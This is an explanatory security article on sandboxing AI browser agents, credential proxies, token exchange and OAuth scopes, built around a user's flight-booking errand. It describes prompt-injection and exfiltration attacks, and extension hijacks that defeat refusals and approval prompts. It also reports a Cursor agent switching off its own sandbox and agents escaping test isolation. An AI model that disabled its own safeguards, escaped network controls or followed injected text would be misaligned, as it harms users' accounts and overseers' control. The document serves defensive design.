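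These rules must also apply to child processes, the programs that another program starts, because they can bypass checks in the agent's harness. NVIDIA notes that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. A firewall around the whole sandbox avoids this problem because it applies to every connection, regardless of which program opened it.

Even with all this in place, data can still leave through an allowed domain that accepts uploads. Say Ruth allows a document-sharing site where she keeps her holiday plans. The stranger opens an account on the same site and includes its access key in the hidden text. The agent uploads Ruth's data to the stranger's account, and the proxy logs a connection to an approved domain. Cloud storage, code-hosting sites and online forms all have this problem. Banning uploads reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a request to read a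 page can carry data in its address. The stranger would then need some way to see that request. The proxy needs rules about the content of each web request, as well as its destination, to tell Ruth's account from the stranger's.

### AgentBay against an unprotected machine

*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial sandbox with no sandbox. AgentBay gives each session its own virtual machine, with a private file system and an isolated network, and destroys the machine when the session ends. Every interaction with it, from the agent or a person, goes through a single gateway.

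In the first attack, the agent ran a command to delete every file on the system and tried to read the host's environment variables, which often hold credentials. In the second, it visited a page whose script collected local tokens and sent them to an outside server. Piao and colleagues report that the unprotected Linux machine became unstable, exposed its credentials and lost the tokens. In AgentBay, the deletion affected only the disposable file system, and the network policy blocked the connection to the server.

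Such a design ought to produce this result, but the paper is weak evidence that it did. All its authors work for Alibaba Cloud, which runs the service. They don't give the number of runs, and in the introduction they describe the evaluation as "with hypothetical data". They print a deletion command that the GNU version of the tool, standard on most Linux systems, refuses by default. The paper credits a default-deny policy with blocking the outgoing connection, but its description of the design mentions that policy only for incoming traffic and traffic between sessions.

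The second attack was also easy to stop because it sent the tokens to an unapproved address. Uploading them to an allowed domain or hiding them in a DNS lookup would have been a harder test.

### Three places for the browser

When a service has no suitable API, the agent needs a browser, and the most convenient choice is the user's own profile, the folder that holds the browser's cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* points out that Perplexity's Comet browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension and OpenAI's Codex extension all put the agent in the user's logged-in sessions. Ruth's agent could then start work on her flight at once, but it would also have access to her bank account and every other account she is logged in to. Her everyday browser also uses her home connection, so the sandbox's egress rules wouldn't apply to it.

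A separate browser profile starts with no cookies and none of Ruth's extensions. If she logs in only to the airline there, the agent has no bank session to misuse. But both profiles are folders on the same computer, usually under the same user account, so an attacker who breaks out of the browser can read her main profile unless the operating system prevents it.

The third option is a disposable browser that runs on a remote machine and streams its picture to the user. In AgentBay, the agent pauses at the login page, the user types the password into the remote browser, and the agent carries on. An attacker who escapes the browser reaches a machine with none of Ruth's files, and anything they plant there disappears when the session ends. But she has to log in again each time, and the airline may ask for extra proof of identity because it doesn't recognise the computer. She also has to trust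 the company that runs the browser, because it could observe the session.

Piao and colleagues ran an agent on 14 easy web tasks, both in AgentBay and on a physical machine. The reported scores work out to six successes in AgentBay and five on the physical machine. They take this as proof that AgentBay is friendlier to agents, but a difference of one task is too small to support that.

Once Ruth has logged in, the remote browser doesn't reduce the agent's power over the account itself.

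### What agents do to the same-origin policy

In all of these placements, the browser itself has to separate the sites open inside it. It does this with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is a combination of protocol, domain and port, and the policy stops a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. It applies even when one page displays the other in a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

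*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as stopping scripts from automatically moving data between origins without authorisation. An agent that reads a page from one origin and types into a page from another can move data between them without any script breaking the policy.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and asked each agent to summarise them, read frames and tabs, and fill in text fields. They also told each agent to follow the page's instructions, to crudely simulate prompt injection.

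| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | after switching to Agent Mode | after switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes | no |
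| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords | no |

An attack works only if the agent can read across sites, can type into a page, and falls for an injection. In the paper's example, a malicious page displays a sensitive site in a frame and tells the agent to include the frame in its summary. The agent then enters the summary into a form on the malicious page, which submits automatically. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got this to work on Atlas in Agent Mode, along with the reverse attack, in which a malicious frame steals from the page around it. The reverse is the bigger worry for webmail, because many sensitive sites block framing or appear logged out in frames, while pages full of private data may well carry third-party ads.

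Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions, but the researchers had no working injection for them and hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one. The separation between sites in those three was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to injection, which has improved in some products since the tests. Claude for Chrome had the extra power to run its own JavaScript in any page or frame, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it.

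OpenAI declined their report because it lacked what the company considered a full end-to-end prompt injection. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. Roesner called the exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave "really good".

Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory, even without an injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list the animals that a fictional Alice liked, according to several unrelated pages. A fake bank page could leave a false phone number in the agent's memory in the same way, and the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's. Most of the products save chat history to the user's online account, so destroying a disposable browser doesn't necessarily erase what the agent remembers from it.

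Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly propose a separate agent for each origin. Google already limits Gemini in Chrome to origins related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which origins are related and whether a malicious page could influence that decision.

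Strict separation would interfere with Ruth's errand, which is to copy a date from the airline's site into an email. A workable compromise is to give each account its own disposable browser and have the bastion layer pass selected facts between them. The model would still combine what it reads, but a page in one browser could use the agent to read a page in another only through a request that the layer can check.

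### Flaws in extensions and built-in browsers

The choice of profile also determines which other software can reach the agent. In May 2026 the browser-security firm LayerX described a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let any other extension, even one with no special permissions, give it commands. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on the claude.ai page without checking what had inserted the script, so another extension could send commands by inserting its own.

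LayerX used this to share a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository, and email a summary of the user's last five messages before deleting the sent copy. When Claude asked for confirmation, the attacking script repeated "Yes, proceed" until Claude continued. To get past a refusal to share a file, the script renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that instead.

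LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same issue and that a coming release would remove the faulty message handler. The version it released on May 6 kept the handler and added approval prompts. LayerX bypassed the prompts by opening a side panel in the mode in which Claude acts without asking, even if the user had chosen the other mode. *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’* reports that Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. The attack starts from another extension, so it would not have worked in a separate profile with no other extensions.

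Google's Gemini panel in Chrome had a comparable flaw. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that an attacker could use it to turn on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of any website and open local files. Google fixed it in early January 2026. A remote browser would at least have kept Ruth's camera and files out of the attacker's reach.

Some coding tools have a built-in browser so the agent can preview a page or read documentation. On October 29 the firm Forever Security published flaws in five of these tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) traces the flaws in all five to rules the vendors had loosened for the agent's benefit. Normally a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other local files, and only the browser can write to the address bar.

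In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a file in a malicious project let the project read the rest of the disk, including login keys. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to its project folder, but not the background scripts that the page could start. Copilot let a page display a false address. In Cursor, a page with a hidden command led the agent to ask permission to run it, which the user could grant by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, but an agent should never be able to turn off its own sandbox.

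The vendors' responses varied:

- Cursor fixed its flaw within three weeks, without replying to the researchers.
- Copilot also has a fix.
- Microsoft declined the report on VS Code because users are asked whether they trust a project folder. The flaw was still open on October 29.
- Anthropic declined Forever's report on the same grounds, but accepted one that another firm filed a day later.
- OpenAI had not answered a report from July, and Codex was also still unfixed.

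Forever's researcher objected that everybody clicks "Trust" because a coding assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that Forever's report is partly advertising because Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, but considers the technical details well documented.

### Chrome's substitute web, and testing the boundary

A developer can also test an agent without live accounts. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, from November 2026, describes a synthetic web on which the Chrome team tests the browser's agent. The agent uses a Chrome browser inside a gVisor sandbox and goes to real addresses, such as YouTube's. The sandbox captures every connection and sends it to a local proxy, which returns an imitation of the site. Google used the real addresses because a model may behave differently when something suggests that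 it's being tested.

Chrome would normally reject such a proxy for impersonating websites, so Google installs its own certificate authority in the sandboxed browser, and the proxy uses it to issue a certificate for each site as needed. An egress proxy that decrypts traffic needs a similar setup. Whoever controls the certificate authority can impersonate any site to a browser that trusts it, so it should never be installed in the user's everyday profile.

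A group of AI agents builds the sites. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and critics click through the result and report faults. The testers can plant an injection in a page's text, images or hidden labels at any step of a task without a hijacked agent harming anyone. Each run starts from the same clean state. The method can't move Ruth's actual flight, and its results apply to real services only as far as the imitations behave like them.

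Real addresses also make the network rule critical. If the sandbox failed to capture a connection and had another route out, the agent would click on the real site. Isolation failed elsewhere in 2026. Agents under test reached real systems through misconfigured isolation, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

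The operator has to test what the sandbox blocks, because a configuration file only records what someone intended to block. Before Ruth connects an account, and after every change to the set-up, a script inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside server over IPv4 and IPv6, look up an unlisted domain name, read her home folder and change the agent's settings, then repeat the attempts from a child process. The operator should control the outside server and the name server for the test domain, and check their logs, because a lookup can send data out even when the script reports a failure.

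## Keeping passwords and tokens away from the agent

A request from the sandbox must carry Ruth's credentials when it reaches her mail provider. The simplest way to supply them is to put her mail token in the sandbox, usually in an environment variable, which programs running there can read. A hijacked agent can then print the token and send it to someone. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes this risk for the company's own agent, Hermes. A credential proxy keeps the real token outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests.

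### One request, before and after

When Ruth's agent searches her mail for the airline's confirmation, the request leaves the sandbox looking something like this (the addresses and tokens are invented):

```
GET /v1/messages?q=from:airline.example HTTP/1.1
Host: api.mail.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4f9c21
```

The mail provider receives this:

```
GET /v1/messages?q=from:airline.example HTTP/1.1
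Host: api.mail.example
Authorization: Bearer ruths-real-token
```

The method is GET, which here means a request to read something. The path is /v1/messages, and the query is the part after the question mark. The Authorization header carries the token, and "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it.

The connection is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it to find the placeholder. It can do so because the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that the operator controls, as in Google's synthetic web. Hermes uses an open-source program called iron-proxy, mostly for keys to AI providers, but the steps would be the same for a mail token:

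1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy for a connection to the service.
2. The proxy looks for the host on its list of allowed hosts and refuses the connection if it isn't there.
3. The proxy issues its own certificate for that host and decrypts the request.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. It encrypts the request again, forwards it and writes a log entry.

Hermes puts the placeholder in the variable where software normally looks for the key, so existing programs work unchanged.

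fnox, another open-source tool, uses rules that specify more than the allowed hosts. According to its documentation, *Credential proxy*, each rule names a secret, a domain, a header, and the allowed methods and paths. In the documentation's example, the proxy inserts a GitHub token only into the Authorization header of GET, POST or PATCH requests for one owner's repositories, so a DELETE request wouldn't get the token. fnox also verifies the destination server's certificate before sending a secret, so an impostor at the same address wouldn't get it either.

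The proxy must replace the placeholder with the real token only in specific places. If it did so everywhere, a hijacked agent could write the placeholder into an email to a stranger, and the proxy would send the real token. fnox avoids this by replacing the placeholder only in the header that the rule names.

Some services never receive the secret itself. With Amazon's cloud, for example, a program uses the secret to compute a signature for each request, so the proxy would have to do the signing instead of swapping one string for another. Iron-proxy doesn't cover such services in Hermes. If their credentials are present, the sandbox holds the real ones. The set-up tool gives a warning but doesn't stop the proxy from starting.

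### What the proxy guarantees

If no real credential enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak one, even when an attacker fully controls the model. But the agent can misuse the account through the proxy, which attaches Ruth's token to any request that the rules allow.

Rules about methods and paths don't prevent much of this. A search for password-reset messages has the same host, method and path as a search for the airline's confirmation. If Ruth allows her agent to send mail, fnox's rules can't limit who receives it, because the recipient is in the body of the request, where those rules don't apply. The stranger can therefore get the reset message without having her token.

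The proxy does prevent the stranger from stealing the token and using it from another computer, for requests that the proxy would refuse, or after the agent has finished. Without the token, the stranger has to work through the agent while it is running.

The condition "by any route" is easy to break. The fnox documentation warns that its proxy is not a sandbox. A program running under Ruth's user account can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration or run fnox's command for fetching a secret. The agent therefore has to run in a container or virtual machine that can't reach the credential store.

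Nous Research similarly admits that some programs could bypass iron-proxy by opening a direct connection. Those programs could leak only a placeholder, but the sandbox still needs its firewall to protect Ruth's mail.

Hermes keeps the real keys out of the sandbox only if the user turns on its proxy, which is off by default. Hermes then refuses to start the sandbox if the proxy isn't running, but the user can turn off this check, which puts the real keys back into the sandbox.

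### Stolen placeholders

The agent can leak the placeholder, but the stranger can use it only by sending requests through Ruth's proxy, which exchanges it for the real token. The mail provider has no record of the placeholder and will reject it.

Outsiders can't normally reach that proxy. On macOS and Windows, iron-proxy accepts connections only from the same machine. On Linux, it listens on an address that the machine's containers can reach, so another container on the default network could replay a stolen placeholder, though only to an allowed host. A proxy shared by several agents should check which sandbox each request comes from and accept a placeholder only from the agent it belongs to.

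A hijacked agent can replay the placeholder from inside its own sandbox, but it could already send those requests, so the attacker gains nothing.

fnox generates a new placeholder for each session unless the user has set one, whereas Hermes keeps its placeholders until the user asks for replacements. Nous Research says the protection fails if an attacker steals the certificate authority's private key or redirects the sandbox's traffic to another proxy.

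### Secrets in replies

A service can also give the agent the real token by accident. Some test pages and error messages repeat the request's headers, which by then contain the real token. fnox looks for the secret in each response and replaces it with the placeholder. A search for the exact string would miss a copy that the service had encoded or cut short, so it is safer to also keep pages that repeat headers off the list of allowed paths.

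This kind of filter can find only secrets the proxy already holds. If a settings page lets the account's owner create a new access key, the reply to a creation request contains a secret the proxy has no record of. The rules should therefore block requests to create keys.

### Giving the agent a short-lived token

The layer could give the agent a token that expires quickly instead of inserting credentials itself. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares these two approaches and a third, weaker one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Hartman submitted as an individual to the IETF, an internet standards body. It is not a standard, and it expired on September 30, 2026.

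Hartman's broker has two main parts, one that only decides on requests and one that only handles credentials. The agent submits a signed request with its identity, the service, the action, the scope it wants and a lifetime (60 seconds in the draft's example). The request also includes a justification, which investigators can read afterwards but the deciding part must ignore. This is sensible because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive justification.

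The draft's three models differ as follows:

| | Proxy | Short-lived token | Real credential, revoked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No real credential | A real token for seconds or minutes | The real long-lived credential |
| What calls the service | The broker | The agent | The agent |
| Supported services | Any | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| After a leak | Minimal damage | Usable until it expires | Usable until revoked, or indefinitely if that fails |
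| Extra delay | On every request | Once per token | None |

The word "any" overstates what the proxy can do, because there are signed requests that iron-proxy can't handle. Hartman concedes that a proxy has to understand the formats of every service behind it.

Hartman recommends using short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, and revoking the real credential afterwards only as a last resort. With short-lived tokens, the broker handles one request per token instead of every call, so it is less likely to become a bottleneck.

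For live accounts, I think the proxy is the better default. Once Ruth's agent has a token, it calls the mail provider directly, so the bastion layer can't check individual calls or filter the replies. Sixty seconds is enough time to find a password-reset message. The sandbox would also need a direct connection to the provider. Hartman advises operators to block direct traffic between agents and the services behind the broker, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's recommended model. The draft suggests intercepting the traffic to check the tokens, but that would put a proxy back in the path of every request.

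Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, also argues that the draft has its preference backwards, because a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. He adds that a company's login system can't produce tokens for services such as GitHub, Slack and Salesforce. For those services, a user has to approve access once in a browser, and the gateway has to store the resulting tokens. Posta isn't neutral, since he is describing a product that uses the proxy model, but the draft itself lists the token in the agent's memory as a weakness.

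### Token exchange

If the layer uses short-lived tokens, it needs a way to obtain them. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard method for trading one token for another. The client sends a token that represents the user to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It can also name the service where it wants to use the new token and the scopes it wants. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token. In the standard's example, a web server trades a user's token for one intended for a single backend service and valid for one minute.

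The new token can identify only Ruth, which the standard calls impersonation. The mail provider then can't tell the agent apart from her. With delegation, the token identifies both Ruth and the agent acting for her, so the provider could list the agent's actions separately in its history. The authorization server decides whether to issue such a token.

A client that names several services and several scopes in one token exchange is asking for every scope at every service, which can give it more authority than it needs. Suppose Ruth's agent needs to read mail, send mail and read the calendar. A single request for "read" and "send" at both services covers four combinations, including sending calendar invitations. The layer should therefore request a separate token for each service.

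The exchange normally leaves the original token valid, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the client, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others. The bastion layer should make the exchange itself and never give the agent the original token.

### Tokens tied to a key

A short-lived bearer token still works for a thief until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), specified in *RFC 9449* by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, makes a stolen token useless without the matching private key. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server binds the token to the public key. For each request, the client signs a proof with the private key. The proof contains the request's method and address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server can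 also require the proof to include a value it chose, so that an attacker can't prepare proofs in advance.

The proof doesn't cover the request's body, query or other headers. For Ruth's mail search, the signed method and address would be the same whether the agent was looking for the airline or for password resets. A proof for sending an email wouldn't cover the recipient or the text. Fett and colleagues kept the signed part small because whole web requests are difficult to reduce to one standard form, and they rely on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering.

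An attacker who controls the client can make it sign any request, so they don't need to alter an existing one. Fett and colleagues put this problem outside DPoP's scope in the case of malicious scripts in web applications, because there is probably no feasible defence at that level. A hijacked agent with access to the key can also sign any request. If the key is an ordinary file in the sandbox, the agent can send it out of the sandbox along with the token.

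DPoP also requires the service to check the proofs, and Posta says the overwhelming majority of tokens for online services have no such check. DPoP can still be useful between the sandbox and the proxy. For services that don't support it, Hartman has the proxy verify the agent's proof before inserting the real credential. Another container that stole a placeholder then couldn't use it without the private key, which addresses the remaining concern about replay.

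A July 2026 draft by Sweeney proposes delegation tokens bound to specific operations and resources, with the underlying account tokens hidden from the agent. Such a token could grant much narrower access than "read mail for a minute", but this is also an individual proposal.

### Logging in through a browser

Suppose Ruth's airline has no API for customers, so her agent has to use the website, where the login form requires a password. The bastion layer can fill in the form outside the model's view. When the agent reaches the login page, a program it can't control checks that the page's domain matches the one saved with the password, then fills in and submits the form. The model receives only confirmation that the login succeeded. 1Password for Agents, a product from October 2026, provides autofill outside the model's view.

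A script in the page can read the password in a password field, even though the screen shows only dots. The layer therefore has to prevent the agent from running scripts or inspecting the page until the form is gone. It should also withhold screenshots until then, because some forms have a button that displays the password.

After login, the session cookie matters more than the password, because anyone who copies it may be able to use the account without a password or login code. The cookie may stay valid for days. A website can block scripts on its pages from reading the cookie, but an agent can still read it if it can open the browser's profile folder or control the browser through its debugging interface.

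The safest solution is to run the browser outside the sandbox, so that the agent can only request clicks and typing and receive the contents of the page. Alternatively, the proxy can treat the cookie like a token, giving the browser a placeholder and putting the real cookie back in each request, though this breaks websites whose own scripts need the cookie's value. In either case, the layer should log out when the task ends instead of just closing the window.

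How to handle a one-time code depends on where it comes from. An authenticator app computes its codes from a secret shared with the website, so the layer can store the secret and fill in the code itself. This is convenient but puts the password and the second factor in the same place. Emailed codes arrive in the mailbox that the agent reads, so the layer has to remove them before the agent gets the messages. If the code goes to Ruth's phone, she has to enter it herself.

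Passkeys avoid most of these problems. A passkey is a private key that signs a challenge from the website, and the browser uses it only on the domain it belongs to. The agent has no password to read, and a fake login page gets nothing that works on the real site. The layer can hold the passkey, or Ruth can approve each login on her own device. The website still sets a session cookie after login, and that cookie needs the same protection as any other.

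### When the credential manager is a model

A designer might instead give the passwords to a separate AI agent and instruct it to guard them. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested such an arrangement in a simulated web. In their team, a dispatcher assigns the user's task to one of five specialist agents, such as a shopper or a file handler. Only one agent, the credential manager, can access the saved passwords. For comparison, a single agent did the same tasks with the same tools.

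Malla and Siby used four models and ran each set-up with ordinary prompts, with added security instructions, and with a planning step before the agent acted. They tested two attacks that steal login or session data. Each attack had 12 runs per combination, or 288 in total. A third attack crashes a team by getting its agents to hand a task back and forth. It doesn't apply to a single agent, so it had 144 runs.

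In the password attack, the user asked the agent to answer an email from Bob and visit his link. The link led to ebuy.shop, which showed a fake Amazon login page. The agents submitted the user's complete Amazon login in 241 of the 288 runs.

In the session attack, a shop showed a session error at checkout, and the user had told the agent to look online for fixes. A planted forum post advised saving the session data, including the login token and cookies, to a file and uploading it to a "Header Validation Service" owned by the attacker.

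The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker got the complete login or session data. Each figure covers 36 runs across all three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Password, single agent | Password, team | Session, single agent | Session, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
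| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

A dedicated credential manager didn't protect the password, and with GPT-5.4 the team of agents did much worse than the single agent. Malla and Siby attribute this partly to lost context. The shopping agent told the manager that it needed the Amazon password, and the manager accepted the request without checking where the page came from.

In five runs, the agent noticed that the page's title didn't match its address, but in three of them it leaked the login anyway. After finding no password for ebuy.shop, it tried again with the one for Amazon.

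An ordinary autofill program would compare ebuy.shop with amazon.com and leave the password field empty, regardless of how the page looked or what another agent said. That would have stopped every password leak in this test, as long as the agents couldn't also read the passwords some other way, such as through the tool that decrypted saved passwords for them. Malla and Siby call for deterministic controls but didn't test any.

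Security instructions in the prompt gave uneven protection. Against the password attack, they reduced the team's leak rate from 100% to 75% with GPT-5.2 and from 92% to 58% with GPT-5.4, but made little difference with the Claude models. They worked better against the session attack, eliminating leaks in four of the eight set-ups.

A prompted manager may be more capable than the study suggests. Even the study's stricter instructions, which forbid disclosing passwords in many different ways, don't include comparing the page's domain with the saved one. Newer models might also be harder to fool. But a better prompt would still leave the decision to a model that can read the attacker's page, even though comparing two domain names doesn't require a model.

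In the session attack, the file handler saved the data and uploaded it. The data never passed through the credential manager, so even a perfect manager wouldn't have helped. A proxy that blocked connections to unlisted destinations would have stopped the upload.

### Many secrets in one place

A credential proxy moves secrets out of the sandbox and into a single store, which becomes an attractive target. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. The attackers added a credential-stealing program to LiteLLM's published packages. According to Hartman, their wider campaign took an estimated 300 GB or more of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

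Posta concedes the same about his own design, which puts every user's tokens for every connected service in one database. His company addresses this by encrypting the tokens and having a separate component authorise each decryption, so that the database's software can't decrypt them with its own credentials.

Hartman rates a compromise of the component that handles credentials as critical. The draft requires that component to fetch a credential only when needed and erase it from memory immediately after use. This reduces exposure less for a proxy than for a broker that issues short-lived tokens, because the proxy needs the real credential for every request. Hartman also recommends planting fake credentials in the store and raising an alarm if anything tries to use one.

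Ruth can also limit which credentials she puts in the store. Moving her flight requires only her mail, calendar and airline accounts, so her bank password doesn't belong there. Where a service offers tokens, she should store one instead of her password for that service.

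## Limiting which account data the agent can read

Even without the mail token, a hijacked agent can search Ruth's whole archive through the bastion layer unless the layer limits what it returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats limiting output as a separate level of least privilege. A designer should restrict how much output reaches the model and redact sensitive fields, in addition to restricting the agent's tools and their arguments.

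Suppose Ruth's mailbox holds 20,000 messages, 12 of which the airline sent in the last 90 days. (All the mailbox figures in this example are invented.) The agent's access can be anywhere from coarse to fine:

| Level | What the agent gets | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 20,000 messages, the settings, and the power to send and delete | Nobody |
| Service-defined scope | 20,000 messages, read-only | Mail provider |
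| Filtered view | 12 messages from the airline | Bastion layer |
| Redacted record | A few fields from one message | Bastion layer |
| Named reference | A label such as "booking reference", without the value | Bastion layer |

### What Google's and Microsoft's scopes can limit

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail. Microsoft has a similar set of mail permissions in Graph, the API for its online services. The main ones compare as follows:

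| What it allows | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sender, subject and similar details of every message, but no bodies | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Reading every message in full | gmail.readonly (also shows the settings) | Mail.Read |
| Sending mail as the user, without reading any | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Changing the contents of the mailbox | gmail.modify (also reads and sends, but can't delete mail without going through the trash) | Mail.ReadWrite (also reads and deletes, but can't send) |
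| Changing the settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

The layer needs only a read scope and a send scope for Ruth's mail. With no other scopes, even a faulty layer can't delete her archive or add a forwarding rule.

According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any program that connects through an older mail protocol, such as IMAP, needs the broadest Gmail scope, which allows it to delete mail permanently. Google sorts its scopes into three tiers, which determine how strictly it vets an app but don't affect what a token can do.

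None of the scopes in the table limits access by sender, label or date range, or restricts who the agent can send to, so Ruth can't grant access to only "mail from the airline" or "mail from last month". Access without message bodies would hide the flight details but still show subject lines, where some services put login codes. A few Gmail scopes cover messages only while the user is running an add-on inside Gmail, which doesn't suit an agent that works on its own.

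Microsoft's permission names specify a resource, an operation and a constraint, which sets how far the app's access extends within an organisation. For example, Mail.Read.Shared covers mail that other people have shared with the user. With Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an administrator can also restrict an app to particular mailboxes, but not to part of a mailbox.

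Finer scopes are possible. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, an administrator can give an app access to selected items in a list. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes still wouldn't be enough, because a scope permits a type of operation, while a task requires that operation with particular arguments, such as a recipient's address. Some of those arguments come from another service. Ruth's agent should email her sister at whatever address is in Ruth's contacts, and her mail provider can't define a scope for that in advance.

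That argument is stronger for sending than for reading. A scope limited to mail from a single sender would hide nearly all of Ruth's mail from the agent, even if it couldn't express everything about her errand. Neither provider offers such a scope, so the layer has to do the filtering.

### MiniScope

The layer should still hold the narrowest scopes that work, but these can be hard to identify. Google Calendar's API has 37 methods, each a single operation such as reading an event, and apps can reach 24 of them through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Scope names can also be misleading. According to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), Outlook's Mail.ReadWrite doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, although its name suggests that it does.

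Their system, MiniScope, chooses the scopes automatically. Like a bastion layer, it sits between the agent and the services and keeps the real credentials. It works in five steps:

1. It reads each service's documentation to find which methods each scope authorises. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it ranks the first scope below the second.
2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
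3. A solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any that the user has already granted.
4. The user approves each new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it.
5. A checker compares every call with the granted scopes before attaching the real credential.

The third step solves an integer linear program to find the set of scopes that covers every planned call at the lowest total cost. By default, a scope's cost is the number of methods it authorises. If Ruth's agent plans only to search and read Gmail, the solver should choose the read-only scope over the one that can also modify and send mail.

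Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. They also asked language models to choose the scopes from the same documentation. The three proprietary models, all from 2025, matched the solver's optimum 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. When the models chose wrongly, they often granted too much access. Depending on the model and the type of request, the chosen scopes allowed an average of 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's.

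MiniScope also added little delay. A request involving several applications took 5.23 seconds, compared with 4.91 seconds without any checks and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. These times exclude waiting for the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, but the agent kept those permissions for every later task.

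The solver also found excessive permissions in six connectors, the ready-made links between chatbots and accounts. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although its interface advertised only reading. Claude's Gmail connector requested no unnecessary permissions. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025.

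The "optimum" in these results depends on MiniScope's own rule for ranking permission sets, and often no single set is clearly the smallest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this using tasks generated from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks had two or more minimal sets, and in any pair of these, each set allowed something the other did not. For Google tasks built around a single resource, the share was 3.2%.

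In one of Xu's examples, an app needs to read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes would be enough. One allows 286 methods, including some that can write data, while the other is read-only but allows 565 methods across more services. A rule that picks the scope with the fewest methods would choose the one that can write data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant, and Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different rule for choosing between scopes.

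Models may also have become better at choosing minimal permissions. When Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient permission sets, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. However, choosing from a list is easier than assembling a set from documentation.

For Ruth, the bigger problem is that MiniScope's default cost counts the methods a scope allows, not the messages it exposes. A scope that allows only searching and reading still exposes all 20,000 messages. In an example from the paper, a hostile email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email. Deleting it requires a broader scope, so the user gets a chance to refuse. The stranger's instruction to Ruth's agent needs only searching, reading and sending, which her errand already requires, so MiniScope would let the agent forward the reset message without asking her again. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks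 that stay within the granted permissions.

### Twelve messages out of 20,000

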